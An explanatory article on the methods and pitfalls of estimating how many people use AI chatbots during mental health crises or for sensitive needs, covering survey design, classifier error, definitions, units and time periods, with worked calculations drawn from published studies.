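# Estimating how often people use AI systems in crisis or for sensitive needs

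## Why this use is hard to count

People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, draft emails and write code, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI to talk to an invented character. Some people turn to these programs when they are suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality. Many more do so when they are lonely or have a worry they would rather not share with anyone they know.

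Crisis use is when someone showing signs of acute danger, such as suicidal intent, psychosis or mania, uses an AI system. Sensitive use includes crisis use and any other use people may want to hide, such as for emotional support, companionship, sexual topics or private health questions. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published figures for such support ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

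People in crisis send chatbots more varied messages than the word "crisis" suggests, and little of what they type would sound like a call to a crisis line. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. For 40%, the trigger was trouble with another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. Another 28% described an existing condition getting worse, 25% described a general sense of overwhelm, and four people (8%) were actively suicidal. In the conversation, 44% vented, 19% wanted advice and 11% asked for facts. One person wanted help wording a message to end a friendship. Another, whose heart rate had hit 200, asked ChatGPT when to go to hospital.

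People also have reasons for choosing a program over a person, and those reasons bear directly on counting. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for support. The most common reason, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry someone else. Some 27.7% thought their concern was not serious enough for professional help, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him in the event of a hospital admission. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 71.3% were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Much of the silence, then, is deliberate, and it comes from people who have someone to tell. (Both studies recruited only people who already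 used chatbots this way, so neither can show how common the practice is.)

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had left her job as a public health policy analyst. In autumn 2024 she complained to her parents of poor sleep and anxiety, which they attributed to job hunting. She died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her best friend had known how bad things were, and her therapist, according to her mother, did not know she was suicidal. If asked, the people around her would have described someone anxious about finding a job. Months after her death, the friend found on her laptop a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry.

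### Asking people and reading logs

Researchers can estimate this use either by asking people about it or by going through records of conversations and counting the ones that qualify.

The first difficulty with asking people about this use is that they may conceal it. One respondent to Ajmani and colleagues, who had used Character.AI to find the motivation to get out of bed, found it "too embarrassing" to admit to using AI that way. Survey researchers call the resulting error social desirability bias, in which people give the answers they think others approve of. It is strong in this area even when honesty would bring help. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of social media posts, cites earlier research in which around 90% of people kept significant information from their clinicians, most often about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Over half of people who died by suicide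 had denied having such thoughts. The teenagers in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of adolescents who self-injure, asked AI the questions they were too uncomfortable to ask in person. The same discomfort could also keep people from telling an interviewer about this use.

In a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 63.3% of those who reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Anyone who also hid this use from the survey was counted as a non-user, and researchers cannot identify them from the responses. In addition, only 1,009 of the 1,727 young people invited responded.

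Honest respondents can still give a wrong answer, either because they forget or because they never thought of what they did as seeking support. In the accounts that Ajmani and colleagues gathered, 16% of people went to sleep after the conversation, and they may remember little of it when surveyed a year later. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei uses the term "relational drift" for the process in which someone who uses a chatbot for everything else slides into talking to it about their life. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that, of nine people interviewed about their delusional episodes involving a chatbot, over half had started with practical work tasks. It also reports an estimate by the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that collects such cases, that only about 5% of its cases began with a person looking for therapy. Both groups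 are small or self-selected, but they make it plausible that some of the people in most trouble would sincerely answer "no" to a question about "using AI for mental health."

Surveys can also overcount. McBain and Cantor's team asked about advice when feeling "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", which covers many ordinary bad days. Bodner and colleagues warn that some respondents to online polls may be bots.

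Logs don't depend on users' memory or candour, but they omit anything the user left out. A person may ask for a breathing exercise without saying why. Another may disguise the question, as one woman did when she wanted to know about her own condition and asked ChatGPT how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. A worried sister or a nursing student could have sent the same message. OpenAI notes that even when the signs are present, they can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. It is just as easy to count people who aren't in crisis, because novelists and worried friends also write about suicide.

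Each company holds only its own logs. If someone discusses spreadsheets with ChatGPT and despair with a companion app, OpenAI's logs will contain no sign of the despair. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on donated or public collections of chats, and Mills Rodrigo attributes this limited access largely to the companies' deliberate opacity.

### The vocabulary of error

Prevalence is the share of a stated group (people, conversations or messages) that has a stated feature in a stated period. Suppose a service handles 10,000 conversations in a week and 100 of them show signs of crisis. The prevalence is 1%. At real volumes nobody can read everything, so companies and researchers use a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as having the feature or not. Today it is usually a language model with written instructions. Suppose it sorts the week's conversations like this:

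| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, known in medicine as sensitivity, is the share of relevant conversations that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant conversations that it does not flag, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%. Precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are relevant, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. Reporting the flagged share as the prevalence would give 1.79%, well above the true 1%, even though the classifier missed a fifth of the relevant conversations.

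Real classifiers show the same pattern. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, checked their classifier against human readers on 370 conversations. Its recall was 87% and its specificity 95%, but its precision was only 67%, so about one in three flagged conversations was flagged wrongly. Irrelevant conversations are so numerous that wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces many false positives.

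Errors also differ in whether a larger sample reduces them. It does reduce random error, which comes from chance in who is selected. Suppose 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support, and a survey asks 900 randomly chosen adults, who all answer honestly. One such survey might find 9% and the next 11%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a true share *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is one percentage point here. With 90,000 people, it falls to a tenth of a point.

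Bias is error that pushes an estimate in the same direction every time. If 10% of people use AI this way but four in ten of them deny it, surveys will average 6%. Surveying 90,000 people will make the result more consistent, but it will still be about 6%. Company logs are so large that their random error is often negligible, and nearly all the uncertainty about them comes from possible bias.

Rare uses are hard to count because even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose a method misclassifies 1% of users and 1% of non-users in a group of 100,000 people, because a classifier misreads a message or a respondent ticks the wrong box. If half the group uses AI in a given way, the method misses 500 of the 50,000 users and wrongly counts 500 non-users, so the total is still 50,000. If only 1 person in 1,000 uses AI that way, the method misses 1 of the 100 users and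 wrongly counts 999 non-users, for a total of 1,098, about eleven times the true number. Keeping false additions to a tenth of the real cases would require a specificity of about 99.99%. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

Rare behaviour is also hard to measure with small surveys. If one person in 1,000 has a habit, a random sample of 1,000 people will include one such person on average, but more than a third of such samples will include none.

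### Who needs the number, and how wrong it can be

A company staffing a safety team needs to know how many conversations its reviewers will have to read, including false alarms. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, 1 in 1,000 of which is a crisis, and a classifier that catches 90% of crises and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations. Each day it flags 900 real cases and 999 false ones. If each reviewer reads 200 conversations a day, the company needs ten reviewers. If crises are twice as common, it needs fourteen, but if the classifier wrongly flags 1% of other conversations, it needs 55. The company can therefore plan staffing with a rough estimate of prevalence, but it needs a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

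Companies can judge a safeguard by comparing responses before and after it is introduced. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% to 80% in sensitive conversations. A classifier that misses some poor responses does little harm to this comparison if it misses the same share each time. Suppose poor responses fall from 1,000 to 500 and the classifier catches 60% of them both times. The company counts 600, then 300, and correctly reports a halving. If the classifier instead catches 80% the second time, the company counts 600, then 400, and the safeguard looks less effective than it is. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for reasons like this. A harder problem is that the conversations a classifier misses are probably those where people speak indirectly, and the chatbot may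 also respond worst in those.

Public health planners need a roughly accurate count of people across all services. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), which announced the youth survey, estimated that about 8.2 million people, or 19.2% of the age group, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, close to the 19.8% who reported receiving counselling. The two measures are not equivalent, since asking a chatbot a single question is very different from a course of counselling. Still, a planner deciding whether chatbots belong in a youth mental health strategy would reach the same answer at 15% or 24%. Errors that differ between groups are more dangerous, because they could direct money to the groups most willing to report use instead of those most in need. Girls and young women in that survey reported more use than boys and young men, but the answers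 alone cannot show how much of the gap is due to actual use and how much to willingness to admit it.

Detection error that varies from company to company is a problem for regulators. California's companion chatbot law, in force since the start of 2026, calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. In their study of chat transcripts, McBain and colleagues point out that duties of care and safety thresholds depend on whether anyone recognises an interaction as being about mental health. They want companies to report in standard tiers, with crisis conversations separate from broader emotional ones. Shared definitions would help, but would not remove differences in detection. If two services each have 100 users in crisis per 100,000, one whose classifier has 50% recall reports 50, while one with 90% recall reports 90. The service with better detection appears almost twice as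 dangerous, and a rule that punished high counts would discourage it from detecting cases.

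## Deciding what to count: definition, unit and period

Before choosing a method, a researcher has to define the target quantity: what counts, among whom, per what unit and over what period. Surveys of US teenagers listed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) show how much these choices can affect the result. In one, 13% reported using generative AI for emotional support. In another, 52% regularly used AI for companionship, and in a third, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. All three figures could be right, because they measure different things. The third is not the share of teenagers with AI companions, since several respondents could answer yes because they know the same user.

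Estimates depend on who is surveyed as well as how the question is worded. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two large samples of US adults in which 24% and 35% had used language models for mental health purposes. In a third sample, of people with a past or present mental health condition, the figure was 49%.

### Two definitions, one set of transcripts

Surveys like these differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the definition. McBain and colleagues' transcript study kept the data fixed and varied only the definition. They took 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors may not resemble other users. A language model scored each conversation 0 (absent), 1 (limited or peripheral) or 2 (central) in four domains. Topicality is how central mental health is to the conversation,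 and intent is how far the user is seeking help or guidance. Clinical language covers diagnostic and treatment terms, and affective risk is the severity of distress or crisis.

Their expansive definition included any conversation with a topicality score of at least 1, which gave 30,394 conversations (4.90%). Their conservative definition required an identifiable real person as the participant and an explicit request for help with a psychological problem, which gave 1,317 (0.21%). The expansive count is 23 times as large. The 95% confidence intervals, which reflect only sampling error, are narrow (4.84% to 4.95% and 0.20% to 0.22%), so a bigger sample would not bring the two figures closer. Neither figure is corrected for the classifier's mistakes.

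The 0.21% figure is not the share of conversations in which someone is in crisis, because the conservative definition counts requests for psychological help. It includes a person who asks for help with mild exam nerves but misses a person in acute danger who doesn't ask for help. Ajmani and colleagues cite a test message in which the writer mentions losing a job and then asks which New York bridges are taller than 25 metres. A count of crises should include messages like this, even though they contain no request for psychological help.

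McBain and colleagues set out to explain why OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages while Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, reported that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The second figure is 7,200 times the first. A 23-fold difference between definitions accounts for part of that gap, but the figures also differ in unit, period and group studied, and "companion" is looser than any definition the team tested.

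### How far human readers agree

Two of the researchers each read the 370 randomly chosen conversations used to check the classifier and marked them as related to mental health or not. They disagreed on 22, which a third researcher settled without seeing the first two ratings. Raw agreement was therefore 94%, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was much lower at 0.65.

Kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

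κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share to expect if each reader handed out the same number of yeses at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the two readers said yes equally often, the published figures fit this table:

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 24 | 11 | 35 |
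| First reader: no | 11 | 324 | 335 |
| Total | 35 | 335 | 370 |

By chance, both readers would say yes in (35/370)², or 0.9%, of conversations and no in (335/370)², or 82.0%, so they would agree on 82.9%. They actually agreed on 94.1%. That is 11.2 points above chance out of a possible 17.1, which is a ratio of 0.65.

When nearly everything is a "no", readers can agree most of the time but still disagree about many of the cases that matter. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners rate 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". With agreement held at 88%, kappa is 0.18 when almost all the shared ratings are "yes" and 0.77 when they divide evenly. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative in very lopsided tables. A middling kappa therefore does not prove that the readers were careless.

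For estimating prevalence, the table is more informative than either summary. At least one reader said yes to 46 conversations, and both said yes to 24 of them. Counting only those 24 gives a prevalence of 6.5%, and counting all 46 gives 12.4%. So even when two careful people use the same written criteria, their disagreement about where the category ends can change the estimate by a factor of nearly two.

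The check also covered only the broad label. At a prevalence of 0.21%, a random sample of 370 conversations will contain, on average, less than one that meets the conservative definition, so the validation figures provide almost no evidence of how well the classifier finds such conversations.

McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report three tiers instead of a single figure. The first is crisis or high-risk conversations, where services need reliable detection and a way to escalate. The second is clinically framed conversations, such as questions about a diagnosis or a treatment, where the concern is whether the answers are accurate and refer people to care when they should. The third is broad affective or interpersonal conversations, such as those about loneliness, break-ups and everyday stress, where the concerns are emotional dependence and suitability for young users.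 The team did not publish a count for each tier. Anyone who does will need a rule for conversations that fit two tiers, such as one in which a person with a bipolar diagnosis asks about medication and mentions a suicide plan. The simplest rule is to assign each conversation to the most serious tier it fits, so that the tiers can be added up without double counting. OpenAI warns of the same overlap between its own categories.

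### Messages, conversations and people

OpenAI published its estimates for October 2025 in two units:

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is larger because one message is enough to count a person, and most of that person's other messages are about something else. The two shares are linked:

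share of messages = share of users × (relevant messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

For emotional attachment, the message share divided by the user share (0.03/0.15) is one fifth. So if the average user sends 50 messages a week, an affected user sends an average of about ten that count as showing attachment. OpenAI did not publish either average, and without them nobody outside the company can turn a message figure into a number of people. In the suicide row, the definition changes along with the unit. The user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without intent, so the ratio between them can't be used to convert one into the other.

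Counting conversations can mislead in the same way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analysed the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health made up 7.7% of the conversations, but 60.2% of the users had at least one conversation about it. A report could use the same data to describe health as a minor use of ChatGPT or as something most users ask about.

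Counting conversations also requires a rule for turning many messages into one label. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned each health conversation a topic by majority vote among its messages, but judged its safety by its single worst response. Both choices suit their purpose, but in a count of crises, a majority vote would miss one suicidal message among forty about a CV. The label also depends on how much text the model reads. For conversation-level labels in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) gave the model each conversation's title and at most 2,400 characters (a few hundred words) of what the user had typed, so distress that surfaced late in a long conversation would often go unread.

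Researchers who want to describe people must also keep heavy users from dominating the estimate. Sehgal and colleagues calculated the share of conversations about mental health for each of their 766 participants, then averaged those shares. This made little difference in their data, where 3.5% of all conversations were about mental health and the average share per participant was about 3.8%. The gap could be large on a service where a few heavy users talk mostly about mental health.

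### From a week to a year

Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in any given week. How many do so over a year? If they are always the same people, the answer is still 0.15%. If each week is an independent draw and every user is active every week, a user has a 0.9985 chance of not showing such signs in one week, and the yearly share is

1 − 0.9985⁵² ≈ 7.5%

The same weekly figure is thus compatible with yearly figures 50-fold apart. (If nobody ever showed signs in more than one week, the share would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, which is the absolute ceiling.)

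Calculating the yearly share from the weekly one also requires the repeat rate, *k*, which is the average number of weeks per year in which an affected user shows the signs. The yearly share is 7.8% divided by *k*, so it is about 2% if *k* is 4 and 0.6% if *k* is 13. A company that can link a user's weeks together can calculate *k* from its own logs, but OpenAI's announcement did not include it. If people come and go during the year, the same division still gives the number of affected people, but the share has to be taken out of everyone who used the service that year, which is more people than use it in any one week.

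Evidence from outside AI research suggests that the same people are often counted in more than one month. *Factors influencing self-harm thoughts and behaviours* (Paul and Fancourt, 2022) used weekly questionnaires from 49,324 UK adults over about 59 weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 26.1% reported thoughts of self-harm at least once. *Mental Health During the First Year of the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a figure of 18% for roughly the first month of the same project. If 18% had reported such thoughts every month, and each month were independent of the others, the total would have reached about 93%. The real total is probably somewhat above 26.1%, because people who skipped weeks or dropped out could not report thoughts they had later, but it is clearly much closer to what we would see if the same people reported thoughts each month.

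Chatbot use for emotional needs looks similar. In a survey of 2,028 people in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. With independent weeks, a weekly 8% would become nearly 99% in a year. (The comparison is rough, because "weekly" describes a habit, and the share who do it in any particular week also includes some occasional users.)

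*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* comes closest to providing a repeat rate. Of 217 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic who had used chatbots for mental health issues in the previous three months, 31.8% had done so once, 54.4% weekly and 13.8% daily. About 71% of them would therefore do so in any given week, and the three-month total would be only about 1.4 times the weekly one. But the survey had no option between "once" and "once weekly", and patients seeking therapy probably return more often than other users. None of these sources measured explicit suicidal planning in chats, which may come in shorter episodes than suicidal thoughts do. They make 7.5% look far too high, but they don't show how far the true figure is above 0.15%.

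Surveys can collect the missing information with one more question. In England, the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey asked people whether they had ever had suicidal thoughts. *Adults reporting suicidal thoughts, attempts and self harm* describes a follow-up question about whether this last happened in the past week, the past year or longer ago. The answers give weekly, yearly and lifetime figures for the same people. The lifetime figure can be much larger than the yearly one. *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany* reports that in 2024 about 6% of adults there said they had had such thoughts in the previous twelve months, and 18% at some point in their lives.

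Survey questions about a vague period can miss people who use AI only during a crisis. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* asked US adults on how many days in a typical week they used chatbots to deal with mental health concerns. Someone who relied on ChatGPT only during a two-week crisis could truthfully answer zero. Log estimates can be skewed in a similar way when researchers sample only certain hours. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* found that emotional wellbeing made up 3.4% of health queries to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, during the day and 5.2% at night.

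### Borderline conversations

Fiction is the most awkward case. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a character plans suicide is not in crisis, but people also talk about their own lives through invented characters. In the topic scheme of *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ChatGPT histories, roleplay (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%) are separate categories, so someone who tells a made-up companion about real panic attacks may be counted in either. If a tenth of the roleplay conversations were like that, moving them would raise the mental health share to 6.3%. On a companion app, where nearly everything is roleplay, excluding roleplay would remove most of what the researcher wants to count.

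Sehgal and colleagues used labels that suggest a way round this. They recorded each conversation's purpose, with creative play as one option, separately from any mention of death, which they classed as grief, passive self-harm, active self-harm or ambiguous. A researcher can therefore count these mentions with or without fiction. The team describes its labels as exploratory and unvalidated, so the scheme is more useful than the resulting numbers.

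Many people ask on behalf of someone else. In a sample of over 500,000 health conversations on Copilot, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) found that one in seven questions about symptoms or conditions concerned another person, such as a child or an ageing parent. Within emotional wellbeing, 11.5% of conversations were about supporting a child, friend or relative. A father asking what to do about his suicidal daughter is not in crisis himself, so his conversation does not count as crisis use. A company staffing a safety team would still want to know about such conversations, so they are best counted separately. Leaving them out would also affect some groups more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria were about a dependant, against 1% of men's.

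Questions that students and clinicians ask for study or work can inflate any count based on topic alone. Research and academic support accounted for 11.6% of the health conversations on Copilot, about three times the share for emotional wellbeing. A request for help with an essay on the causes of depression would meet McBain and colleagues' expansive definition, and a rise in such requests before exams would look like a rise in distress. Conversations should be excluded based on what the person is asking for, not their job, because nurses and psychology students have crises too.

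The text of a medical question often doesn't show whether the question is personal. In an example from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious. Their classifier labelled such cases as general information, a category that held over 40% of conversations, so they treat their figure for personal health questions, nearly one in five, as a possible lower bound. If a quarter of the "general" questions were personal, that figure would rise to about 29%. A question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous raises the same doubt, with more at stake. It is better to label such a question "unclear" and publish two figures, one with the unclear cases and one without, than to force it into "crisis" or "not crisis", which hides the uncertainty in the estimate.

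### Writing the target down

All these decisions fit into one sentence, which the researcher should write before looking at any data:

> The share of [people, conversations or messages] in [group], on [services], between [start date] and [end date], that [feature], including [borderline cases that count] and excluding [borderline cases that do not].

For a yearly estimate of suicidal crisis use, it might read:

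> The quantity to estimate is the share of adults living in the UK who wrote to any AI chatbot, at least once between 1 January and 31 December 2026, that they intended or planned to end their own life. This includes statements about themselves made during roleplay and excludes fiction, coursework and questions asked on behalf of someone else.

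## Asking people directly

The simplest way to estimate how often people use AI systems in crisis or for sensitive needs is to ask a sample of people whether they have done so. Most published surveys are about milder needs than suicidal planning, such as emotional support or advice when stressed. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers designed the surveys.

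### Who gets an invitation

Researchers draw a survey sample from a list called a sampling frame, and anyone missing from it cannot be selected. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits a standing panel of adults by writing to random addresses in postal service files, which cover an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 members of this panel in June 2026. The survey targeted adults living outside institutions, which leaves out long-stay psychiatric patients.

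KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), from a US health policy research group, combined 1,019 members of a similar panel with 324 people reached by dialling random prepaid mobile numbers. The calls targeted Black and Hispanic respondents, who reported more use of AI for mental health advice than white respondents did. Uninsured adults were also more likely than insured adults to report it (30% versus 14%). A sample with too few people from these groups would underestimate this use.

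Most people who receive an invitation to join a panel never do. In June, 86% of the panel members whom Pew invited completed the survey, but the response rate was only 3% after allowing for everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since left it. The resulting bias is

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*p*ᵣ − *p*ₙ)

where *r* is the response rate, *p*ᵣ is the share of respondents who use AI in the stated way, and *p*ₙ is the share of non-respondents who do. If the shares are 10% and 8% and the response rate is 3%, the survey will be 1.9 points too high. Pollsters reduce this bias by weighting answers so that the sample matches the population on features such as age and education, and KFF also weights by civic engagement and internet use. Weighting does not help if lonely people answer fewer surveys than sociable people who match them on all those features. For crisis use the bias probably runs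 downward, since someone in the middle of a manic episode is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

Researchers usually reach children through their parents. In the November 2025 youth survey by McBain and colleagues, adults on RAND's panel gave consent for the minors in their household, and the minors then agreed for themselves. Parents who supervise their children closely may be more likely to refuse. A child whose parent is nearby also has a reason to answer "no", especially as 63.3% of the young users in that survey had told nobody.

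Convenience samples, which consist of whoever is easy to reach, are harder to interpret. The Sentio survey, which Bodner and colleagues list under its first author, Rousmaniere, recruited 499 US adults with mental health conditions through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. About 49% of those who used language models had used them for mental health support. If a quarter of all adults have such a condition and half of those use language models, the 49% corresponds to only about 6% of all adults. This estimate also assumes that Prolific's members are typical of people with these conditions.

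A large sample is not necessarily representative. Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students* reports that about 21% of 39,761 students had turned to a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. The standard error is only 0.2 percentage points, but the students came from four school boards.

The Jed Foundation, a US suicide prevention charity, has been involved in two youth surveys with very different results. In a national sample of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. The other covered more than 5,500 students, and *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that they came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely,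 anxious or overwhelmed, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Schools that enrol with a suicide prevention charity may have more distressed students than others, but the second survey also covers far more kinds of use. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

### Identity checks and mode

A pollster who recruits by post knows roughly who is answering. In an open web poll, one person can answer repeatedly, an adult can pose as a teenager, and a bot can fill in the form. Bodner and colleagues found that average reported use was 19% in five polls that verified respondents' identity and 35.8% in 14 that did not or did not say whether they had.

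Bots may not explain the whole gap, because the verified and unverified groups also differ in the questions asked and the people reached. The 19% is a plain average of 47%, 5%, 12%, 16% and 15%. The 47% comes from 107 community members who took part in a survey on AI in mental health care, and without that figure the average falls to 12%. The unverified group includes a survey in which 88% of Indian students said they turned to AI in times of stress. Bodner and colleagues warn that 30% to 50% of responses to such polls may come from bots, but judging by its title, the paper they appear to cite for this is about human participants using AI to help with their answers. A fair test of identity checks would give the same questionnaire to verified and unverified samples in the same week.

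People tend to admit more on a web form than to an interviewer. This probably has little effect on the national polls, because few people answer by phone. KFF interviewed 166 of its 1,343 respondents by phone. If the true figure were 16% and half of the users among those 166 denied using AI this way, the poll would show 15%.

### What the question includes

Wording has a larger effect. The table compares the KFF poll and the June survey by Kikuchi and colleagues with four others: the youth survey in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), the November 2025 survey that followed it, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), and Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

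| Survey | Respondents (US) | Use asked about | Period | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues, February–March 2025 | 1,058 aged 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | Ever | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | 1,009 aged 12–21 | Mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Emotional support or advice | "Do you ever" | 10% |
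| KFF, February–March 2026 | 1,343 adults | Mental health information or advice | Past year | 16% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | Ever | 32% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Health information they are uncomfortable talking about | Ever | 18% |

Pew and KFF surveyed American adults in consecutive weeks, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the six-point gap between their results. KFF's category includes looking up the symptoms of depression or comparing treatments, which few people would call emotional support. When KFF asked what people had used AI for, 9% of all adults said they had talked through personal mental health concerns, as they might with a companion, which is close to Pew's 10%. Pew also asked its question only of the 49% of adults who had already said they use AI chatbots, so anyone who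 did not think of their app as a chatbot was not asked.

More people say yes when a survey lists specific purposes than when it uses one general phrase. In February, 20% of adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to get medical advice. In June, Kikuchi and colleagues gave the same panel a list of eight health-related reasons for using a chatbot, and 34% chose at least one. Some of the increase may be real growth over four months, but the list also covered more than advice and may have reminded people of uses they had forgotten. A survey of crisis use would probably find more cases by naming concrete acts, such as telling a chatbot that you wanted to die, than by asking about "mental health support".

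In the same June survey, 39% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. These are opinions about other people, and many of those who gave them do not use chatbots at all, so the percentages don't measure how many people use chatbots for loneliness.

The Common Sense Media figure is high partly because the survey counted search summaries and writing assistants such as Grammarly as AI. By that definition, 86% of children used AI, and 37% of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which gives 32% of all children. Only 67% of children had used a chatbot, so if all these discussions took place with chatbots, nearly half of young chatbot users had discussed such things with one. "Personal problems" could also include a quarrel with a friend. Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S.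 teens turn to AI for emotional support* that a Pew survey of teenagers, which used the narrower phrase "emotional support or advice", found 12%.

Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers produced a similar spread within a single sample. It found that 72% had used AI companions at all, but Michael Robb, presenting the results, reported that only 33% had used them for social interaction and relationships. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives a figure of 12% for emotional or mental health support.

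### Did youth use rise by half?

McBain and colleagues describe the change from 13.1% to 19.2% as a rise of almost half in a year, though only eight or nine months separated the surveys. They note that the wording changed slightly. The second survey added "stressed", asked about "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI", and included Character.AI and Meta AI among its examples. It also drew on one panel, while the first used two.

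Chance is unlikely to explain the 6.1-point difference between the two surveys, which is about three standard errors even after accounting for the first survey's weighting. Only 147 of that survey's 1,058 respondents were aged 18 to 21, and weighting made them represent 37% of the age range. This raises the standard error from about 1.0 point to 1.4, so the survey needed about 1.8 times as many respondents as a simple random sample of equal precision, a factor called variance inflation.

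Nearly all the growth came from people who sought advice less than once a month, so the rise looks less like a surge in reliance on chatbots. People who sought advice at least monthly made up 8.6% of all respondents in the first survey (65.5% of users) and 8.2% in the second (42.8% of users). Most of the growth was also among younger respondents. The published shares imply that use roughly doubled among those aged 12 to 17, from 8% to 16%, while use at ages 18 to 21 rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

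Adding "stressed" to the question could have produced this pattern by leading schoolchildren to count a single question they asked an AI before an exam. A real spread of occasional use among younger teenagers would produce the same pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving each wording to a random half of one sample. With 1,000 respondents, this test would detect a true six-point effect about three times in four.

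### How far back to ask

A third explanation is the word "ever". Anyone who has asked a chatbot for advice once will always be counted, so the total can grow while the number of people asking each month stays the same.

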